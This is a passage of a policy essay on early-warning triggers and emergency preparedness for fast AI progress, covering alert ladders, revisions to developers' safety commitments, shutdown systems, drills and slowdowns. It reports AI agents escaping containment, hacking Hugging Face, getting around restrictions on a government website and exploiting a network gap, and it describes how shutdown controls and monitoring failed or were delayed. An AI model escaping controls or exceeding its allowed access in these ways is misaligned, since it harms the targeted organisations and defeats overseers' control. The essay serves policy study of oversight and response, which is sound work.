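| Limit access for two months | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Halt development for six months | 12 | 40 | 30% |

A halt needs much stronger evidence than extra testing does, even though it averts the most harm. If access limits already avert 20 of the 40, a halt averts only another 20, and its trigger rises to 60%.

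Reversible measures should have a still lower trigger. If the developer can lift the access limits after one month when the alarm proves false, the loss from a false alarm is 0.5 instead of 1, and the trigger falls from 5% to about 2.6%. A halt is harder to undo because rivals may catch up in the meantime.

The rule also shows why developers shouldn't make these decisions alone. A developer that pays the full cost of 1 but would bear only 2 of the 20 in losses has reason to act only when the probability of those losses reaches 50%, which is ten times the 5% trigger that counts everyone's losses.

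People who imagine a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to the common argument that preparing too little for advanced AI is worse than preparing too much. They point out that the harms of excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are diffuse and easy to overlook. The remedy is to estimate those harms as carefully as the losses from preparing too little, though nobody has good figures for either.

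### A ladder of alert levels

Different measures need different triggers, so a single alarm isn't enough. The ladder below is one possible design, and its time limits are starting points for negotiation.

| Level | Evidence | Who declares it | Measures it starts | Expires after | Conditions for cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One surprising result, such as an index score above the forecast range | The developer or a government testing institute | Repeat the tests, notify officials within three days, put response teams on call | 30 days | A more sensitive test finds no unusual rise |
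| Advisory | Two independent kinds of evidence, or a score above the early alarm for a dangerous ability | The testing institute | Give defenders early access, log all internal use, patch the most exposed systems | 60 days | Repeat tests put the ability below the early alarm |
| Warning | Two teams find that the model can do the dangerous task in realistic conditions | A named agency head, within three days of the institute's advice | Limit the model to vetted users inside and outside the company, withhold its weights | 90 days | Protective measures are working and testers can't get around them |
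| Emergency | Serious harm has begun, or the developer can't control the model | A minister with legal power to act | Shut the model off, stop training its successors | 14 days | An outside team confirms that the developer has fixed the cause |

The developer can declare a watch by itself because it usually sees the first sign. Because the developer pays for many of the measures, it can't cancel a watch without the institute's agreement. Officials can skip levels if the evidence is strong enough.

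Expiry dates keep a watch from running so long that people ignore it. The emergency has the shortest limit because it imposes the greatest burden, and the minister must give public reasons for renewing it. An alert's expiry doesn't mean the risk has passed, so officials should make clear whether they tested again and found nothing or ran out of time to test.

The early training results for Claude Mythos Preview could have justified a watch before 24 February 2026, and the Firefox results could have justified an advisory in March. Anthropic gave selected companies access that month, but it chose them itself. Under the ladder, a public institute would have helped choose them, and more software maintainers might have had time to find extra staff.

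Organizations should act at different probabilities depending on how disruptive the action would be for them. A hospital that can easily disconnect an old machine might act at a 2% probability, while a bank that would have to close its website might wait for 20%. Officials should therefore publish a rough probability with each warning level.

Governments may not yet be able to carry out the upper levels. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. They also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a trigger can only start measures that somebody has already prepared. Anthropic's research arm has argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude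 AI is building itself faster than expected*. That would mean deciding who could order a pause and how they would check that developers had complied.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Several developers have made *if-then commitments*, which are promises to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated ability. Anthropic's are the easiest to follow because it publishes a log of changes. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). A later version still allowed it to deploy a model past a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place.

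The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists the revisions since then. These are some of the most relevant:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI able to copy itself and survive independently prompts more testing, no longer automatic safeguards | The level first chosen didn't warrant those safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
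| October 2024 | No fixed sixfold safety buffer below a threshold | Nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be |
| February 2026 | Company plans separated from stricter recommendations for the whole industry | A company that paused alone could leave less careful ones in the lead |
| July 2026 | AI's help with research doesn't count as crossing the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway progress |

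Some of these changes look like learning from experience. A developer that rushes its tests every three months may well miss more than one that tests properly every six months.

The timing of other revisions is less comfortable. Anthropic published the February rewrite on the day staff began using Mythos. The July revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and the reasoning behind the July revision is coherent, because progress needn't accelerate out of control if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. But a warning system should still detect that AI is doing so much of the work, because progress could surge once the slowdown ended.

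In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects leading developers to change or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below it. He would still prefer them to honour the threshold in the harmless cases, and he is right that outsiders can't rely on a promise that holds only when the company agrees with the result.

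Requiring advance notice of changes would help. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. If changes applied only six months after publication, a company could still correct a bad threshold but couldn't easily move one that its next model was about to cross. The company could also report the result under both the old and new wording.

### What crossing the threshold now requires

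Under the July 2026 wording, a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is the observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress described earlier, which counts only if it seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic measures the pace before the doubling over at least three model generations.

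Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective computation used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, but this did not commit it to a halt. At this level, the company plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, and it must get an outside review if it significantly redacts a risk report covering such a model. It promises to delay development, if necessary, only when it has clear evidence of a significant lead or strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures.

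Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards. That may be the most likely case, given that OpenAI nearly matched Mythos within 23 days of its announcement. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but outsiders can't base plans on that.

Google's published triggers give outsiders little early notice. According to FutureSearch, the company reports that Gemini 4 Argon reached neither of Google's critical levels for AI research, but this yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the model was far below them or just short.

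### Observed and expected triggers

A trigger based on observation is easier to check but slower. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes an alarm when a developer makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. If the computation needed to train a given model had been halving every year, it would have to fall to an eighth in those 18 months. The long period makes a fluke less likely, but if the pace doubled overnight and stayed doubled, the alarm wouldn't go off for 18 months. Forethought would also trigger the alarm after one year's progress in six months if AI was very probably the cause.

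Forethought sets the alarm at twice the old pace of AI progress and the danger level at three times. Because progress could jump from one to the other, it adds a second alarm based on a test of, say, ten research tasks. A model that can't do five of them alone probably won't speed up research much, so the test could help a developer detect a dangerous model before seeing any change in pace.

An expected trigger can go off earlier still, but it depends on a forecast the company makes about itself. Anthropic made this kind of determination in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the determination, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's overall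 direction.

It would be sensible to take the less burdensome measures on the basis of forecasts alone, and to require observations before taking the more burdensome ones. A company would then have less reason to keep a worrying forecast to itself, because disclosing it wouldn't stop its business.

### Automatic triggers or judgement?

Supporters of automatic triggers want developers to decide how they will respond to a warning before money and reputation depend on the decision. A company with a finished model and a rival close behind has a strong incentive to ask for another test instead of acting on the warning. Forethought proposes that developers commit to pausing when either of its alarms goes off, unless they have strong protections against theft, sabotage by AI and reckless decisions.

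Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires". They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their meaning when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary. Clymer and colleagues likewise describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

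Sarma and colleagues note that policy did not change dramatically when AI passed professional exams and beat tests designed to last for years. This argument is weaker than it looks, because governments had not promised to respond to these events. The lack of response could equally be a reason to make such promises.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a trigger should lead to a discussion or put a measure into effect.

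Neither automatic triggers nor judgement handled the ambiguous evidence of 2026 well. By February, Anthropic's models were too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so its judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. By autumn, the estimated speed-up was too uncertain to tell whether it was above or below two, so an automatic trigger set at two would have depended on noise. Relying on judgement let the argument continue until November without settling it.

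Under the cost-loss rule, officials don't have to decide whether the true figure is above or below two. They can treat the index estimate of 1.9 as a rough probability distribution, which gives about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. If a doubling would bring a 20% chance of serious harm without new protections, the overall chance of harm is 8%. In the earlier table, that is enough for extra testing and access limits but not for a halt. If the central estimate were 2.1 instead, the chance of harm would be about 12% and the measures would be the same.

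The "one in five" is still a judgement, but officials can argue about such numbers before anyone knows which company the choice will hurt.

The case for automatic triggers is strong for measures that would do little harm if triggered by mistake. A halt needs a human decision, but the rules can specify who decides, by when, and what happens if the deadline passes. Access limits could start automatically unless the agency head publishes a reason to stop them.

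### Keeping credibility when nothing happens

A low trigger produces many alarms that seem mistaken afterwards. If officials act whenever the estimated chance of harm reaches 5%, no harm will follow 19 of 20 alarms at that level, even if every estimate is right.

In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add the share of people who comply with a warning to the cost-loss rule. If that share doesn't depend on how often the alarm goes off, the best trigger probability is still C/L. If false alarms make people stop complying, it should be higher. The tsunami evidence doesn't settle how strong this effect is, so officials would do better to record how people respond to each alert than to assume that false alarms greatly reduce compliance.

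A plateau in AI progress could do more damage than a single false alarm. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warns that politicians might take a plateau as proof that earlier warnings were wrong, and then distrust the proposals and the people who made them. Meanwhile, chips would keep getting cheaper and more businesses would connect AI to their systems. Governments would have just lost interest when progress resumed, and it could then be faster and affect more people.

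Progress has sped up since Leicht wrote, so nobody has tested this prediction. His advice is still sound. He recommends not overstating forecasts, admitting that a plateau is possible, and spending money on expert staff who will be useful either way. Officials can also protect themselves by publishing a probability and an expiry date with each alert. People can then check how often 5% warnings come true, instead of treating each miss as a failed prediction.

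### Waiting for an accident

A visible AI accident, used as a trigger, gives its first victims no lead time. Some people still expect such an accident to persuade governments where forecasts have failed, and it could lead to rules that protect others. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists cases from other technologies.

| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter safety rules; no new US plants begun for decades |
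| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Significant in one region | A treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Significant in one region | Growing opposition to genetically modified crops, which hadn't caused it |
| Covid-19, 2019 | Millions of deaths | Some efforts to ban risky virus research, but no significant policy change |

The strength of the response has little to do with the number of deaths. Some of these outcomes also had other causes. For example, US utilities had cancelled many nuclear plants before Three Mile Island. AI Impacts didn't study every case closely, and a list of famous events leaves out forgotten accidents. The ozone hole is the most encouraging example for a warning system, because scientists had predicted the damage and governments acted on measurements.

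Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives several reasons not to rely on an accident. Near-misses rarely make headlines. If safeguards stop amateurs, the first successful attack may come from a determined group and be very large. Investigators may also take months to discover that AI was involved in a cyberattack, in which case politicians would respond with rules about firewalls rather than AI models.

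The first big scandal might also concern something else, such as a faked video that causes a market panic. Leicht thinks politicians will form their basic views on AI only once, so a misleading first accident could shape the rules for years. He compares this with France's Maginot Line, built for the previous war and bypassed in 1940.

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports him. Investigators knew that AI agents had done it, and it got politicians' attention even though the damage was limited, so near-misses can matter more than he expected. But the Senate hearing was slow to follow, and the companies' accord imposed no new regulatory requirements.

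Leicht's claim that a first accident permanently settles opinion is harder to support. The Chernobyl nuclear accident led to two new treaties, even though Three Mile Island had happened seven years earlier. His point about slow investigations is more practical. Governments could require developers to keep usage logs and train investigators to look for AI's role from the first day of a major cyberattack, while politicians are still paying attention.

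## Preparing for a jump that arrives with little or no warning

Sometimes the first sign of a new AI ability will be the harm it causes. With no lead time, the only protections that help are defences that are already working and measures fast enough to limit further damage.

### How long protective measures take

Measures against AI have two response times, one for using a measure that is ready and one for creating it. A fire brigade, for example, may reach a burning house in ten minutes, but a town can't create a brigade that quickly. The figures for access limits and DNA screening are rough guesses.

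| Measure | Time to use it once it is ready | Time to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a research job | 35 seconds from the decision, at OpenAI | About four months |
| Limit access to a model | Hours | Weeks or months, to vet trusted users |
| Patch critical software | Months or years, until most users install the fix | Not applicable |
| Screen DNA orders | Before each order ships | Months or more, because every supplier needs a system |
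| Order a model off the market | Unknown | More than two years in the EU |
| Agree internationally | Days, if officials already have a contact | About two years for the ozone treaty |

The shortest time comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for stopping models on the company's research computers. OpenAI was still building automated shutdown on 2 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI described the finished system on 18 November, four and a half months after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

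Legal powers take much longer to create. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but the European Commission could not order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model until 2 August 2026. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents. CPO Magazine reports that a developer that failed to comply could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in early September. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that even the first policy steps are at least a year behind AI progress.

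Fixed schedules can also delay an agency that already has the power to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a key US meeting on approving the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If AI progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during a 15-day notice period as it does in five months today.

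The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave the public at most 23 days' warning before a rival nearly matched it. In that time a government could use most of the measures in the table if they were ready, but could create almost none of them. Shutdown systems, lists of vetted users, DNA screening, legal powers and foreign contacts therefore have to be in place before any warning. Patching is too slow even when a fix is ready, so organisations have to keep their software up to date all the time.

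### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. The UK's risk register ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, which is how much of Covid-19 spread. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

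*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes starting with a wide range of possible crises and working out what a government would need to be able to do in each. The researchers chose four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they picked three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether a human approves the decisive action. These give eight combinations per class, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one, producing a library of 28 scenarios.

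This procedure makes the planners' bias easier to see. When US emergency planners chose 15 national scenarios less systematically, 12 of them involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities they drew up leaned towards terrorism too.

The next step is to rate each government capability against each scenario. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and the capability is cutting off that computing power. The raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

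- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective and has no severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only those in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. A third covers only existential scenarios, as someone might insure only against the worst case.

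The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the researchers did most of the rating themselves. Under most rules, coordination inside government and joint action with other countries ranked near the top. Coordination helps in many crises but rarely stops one by itself. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions met the standard in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use.

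Raters thought governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them, with no substitute for any. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would have a 28% chance of getting all 12 right.

The pilot is good evidence that a small team can carry out the method, but weak evidence for any particular ranking, because a different team might choose other scenarios or score them differently. The method also doesn't measure what any real government can do, or indicate when a government should spend money on a capability.

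### What to have ready

The cheapest way to prepare is to decide in advance who will be in charge. Researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis. The UK tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but it has not named a body to work out what AI crises would require across departments. Each lead institution also needs a deputy who can act if its head is asleep or travelling.

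That person needs legal powers that already cover the likely cases. The EU's power to withdraw a model applies to models on the market, but OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face hack was internal and never placed on the market. The Commission might therefore have had no power to stop that model, even if the hack had happened after 2 August.

Officials also need a direct line to whoever is on duty at each developer and large computing provider. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Chatham House found that officials in the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic built their networks during the crisis rather than before it.

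Governments need some staff who can read a model's activity logs and recognise when a developer's explanation doesn't match them. Without such staff, a telephone number for the developer is little use, because nobody can interpret the reply. In quieter periods, the same people can run evaluations and review safety reports.

The most dependable defences work without advance warning. A hospital that keeps tested backups offline can recover from an attack whether or not anyone predicted it. DNA suppliers that screen every order can stop a dangerous one without knowing which AI model helped the customer. Hospitals can also let technicians disconnect a network as soon as it starts failing, without waiting for approval.

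OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage, and that governments should use it to fix insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells AI to defenders, so it benefits from this advice. But these weaknesses are old, and fixing them would help against ordinary criminals even if AI progress slowed. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly recommends that public institutions make plans that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates.

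### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. An outage helped reveal the problem that led to the first stoppage. On 4 July, an internal service that agents were using to pass messages and reach the internet became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

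OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the incident. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

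OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026) explains that the policy promised to "halt further development" at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept many Astra jobs paused but let others continue under its strictest controls. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this kept the promise, because OpenAI also decides which safeguards are adequate.

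Since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The monitoring behind these alerts adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

The next escape came on Sunday 20 September. An agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

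| Step | 20 September | With the 30-minute rule and the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | Within 15 min | 15 min |
| A person acknowledges it | 3 min later | 3 min later |
| The run stops | About 2.5 hours after that | At most 46 min after the escape |

The automatic shutdown failed, and someone eventually stopped the run by hand. The whole response took almost three hours. The rule from August would have required staff to decide about two hours sooner. Most of the delay therefore came between the alert and the order to stop, and the 35-second figure doesn't include that time.

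OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It later extended the pause to training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, and announced this on 25 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conditions for resuming, which were confirmation that the gap was closed and further attempts to break the system. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after adding two independent barriers. It planned to retrain the model involved from scratch.

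The new system cuts off the models' output centrally, so stopping them no longer depends on a researcher's own program having a stop function. It also halts output if the control system itself fails. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the remaining 35-second delay, which comes from a temporary store of permissions.

But the system covers research computers, so it can't recall a stolen copy or stop an open-weight model on somebody else's machine. Both pauses also began after agents had escaped, so they are evidence that a company can react quickly, but not that it can act on a forecast.

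Pausing access to a model can be useful even if training continues. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company withdrew an internal model after staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

### What governments and rival companies would need

To halt a model, a government would have to order a developer or a computing provider to do it, and then check that they had. To act as fast as OpenAI now can, it would need to receive serious alerts directly, have an official on duty who could give the order, and require each developer to keep a tested shutdown system. To check that the order was followed, it would need inspectors with access to logs. In September, OpenAI declined to give two members of Congress the logs from the July hack.

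The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is more optimistic, saying in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already make companies slow down with little setup time. The simplest version would require them to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. A company can quickly switch computers from training to serving customers, but the government would still need legal authority and people to verify the change. The stalled shutdown bill suggests that neither would come quickly.

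Companies could also agree to pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposed. The paper cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, it is easier to agree in principle than to pause when a rival does. In August 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might have required a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. The safeguards may be newer than those escapes, but outsiders needed evidence beyond the company's own statement.

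Support for coordination has grown since July. In an open letter, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Lawmakers behind three state AI laws then issued a statement urging the companies to set up a joint framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

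*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for common limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards worked. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not yet specify the threshold or how to pass. Companies also face a legal risk, since public calls for slower development by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A government could reduce that risk by saying in advance which kinds of joint pause it would allow.

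### Drills that start after the harm

OpenAI discovered during a real escape that its automatic shutdown didn't work. A drill on a harmless test job could have revealed the same fault earlier.

Most public exercises have focused on communication. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to rehearse an AI security incident. After a second exercise that September, it published a guide to sharing information voluntarily. Exercises like these help people learn whom to call, but discussing a shutdown doesn't show whether people can carry one out.

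Many exercises begin with a warning, which gives participants time they may not have in a real crisis. The invented drill below begins with damage, and nobody tells the participants that AI is involved.

| Time | What participants learn | What observers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 02:00 | Computers are failing at three hospitals | Time until someone suspects a common cause |
| 02:40 | A cloud provider sees strange traffic from one customer | Time to reach the provider's and developer's duty staff |
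| 03:30 | The developer finds an alert that its staff dismissed on Friday | Time until the developer tells the government |
| 04:00 | The responsible minister is on a flight | Whether the deputy knows the legal powers and uses them |
| 05:00 | The developer has stopped the model, but the attacks continue | Time until someone looks for copies elsewhere |

Starting the drill on a weekend is realistic, because 4 July was a Saturday and a public holiday, and the September escape happened on a Sunday. During the drill, the developer should also stop a real but harmless job while an outside observer times it. The organisers can repeat the drill without notice a few months later and compare the times. If one step is slower in the second drill, they should fix that step first.

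### Objections to standing powers and capacity

A government could abuse the power to shut down AI systems by punishing a company it dislikes or shutting down a service that its critics rely on. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar danger in its preferred system, in which assessors estimate the risk from each company. It notes that limits on computation would apply to all leading companies equally, which leaves less room for favouritism. Short expiry dates, public reasons and quick court review would help too. None of these fully protects against a government that ignores courts, which is a reason to keep the powers narrow.

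Cost is a weaker objection to the basic measures. Suppose a permanent response team costs $20 million a year and would avert $10 billion of damage in a serious crisis. Under the cost-loss rule, the team is worth funding if the chance of such a crisis is above 0.2% a year. The $10 billion estimate could be far too high, since a team without legal powers or working contacts might avert nothing. Governments also tend to cut such budgets in quiet years, as they did with tsunami buoys.

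Rushed decisions can be bad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recalls that Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, thought that having only 24 hours to decide would have led to a much riskier course. If triggers for action are agreed beforehand, an official with little time has to decide only whether the facts fit them.

Good emergency plans might also make politicians feel they no longer need to slow AI development. That is a reasonable worry, because response can't replace prevention when one failure would be irreversible. But slowing development requires many of the same things as responding to a crisis, including inspectors, legal powers and contacts with developers. For example, a government that can't verify that one training run has stopped would struggle to verify a slowdown across the industry.

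### Slowing development to gain time

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for slowing AI development because safety work takes time at every stage, even if AI does much of that work. In the earlier example of calculating warning time, halving the pace of development would double the lead time while the delays stayed the same, which would raise the time left for action from 2.7 months to 12.

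A short pause does much less. A two-week pause would give officials two more weeks if every developer stopped, but it might give them no extra time if only one did, because a rival could reach the dangerous level on the original date.

The AI Futures Project suggests several longer-lasting limits. One would make companies spend at least 70% of their computation on customers and 25% on safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Another would ban them from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. The second limit would be especially useful for warning, because the public would probably get each new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from other work, which would sometimes be hard.

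The main objection to a slowdown is competition with China. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China as well, since Chinese developers would have less advanced models to imitate or steal. This is probably true of developers who depend on American models, but an American slowdown wouldn't stop those who can make their own advances. The longer a slowdown lasts, the more it would need China's cooperation.

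OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI development may have to slow so that society can "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A separate proposal from the AI Futures Project, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would go further and delay superintelligence until 2040. That would postpone benefits such as new medicines as well as dangers, so its value depends on how serious the dangers are and whether people use the extra years to prepare.

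A slowdown could also end in a jump. During a pause, companies might collect training data and find ways to run models more cheaply, then use all of these gains at once when the pause ends. Governments could reduce this risk by lifting limits in stages and testing models after each stage.
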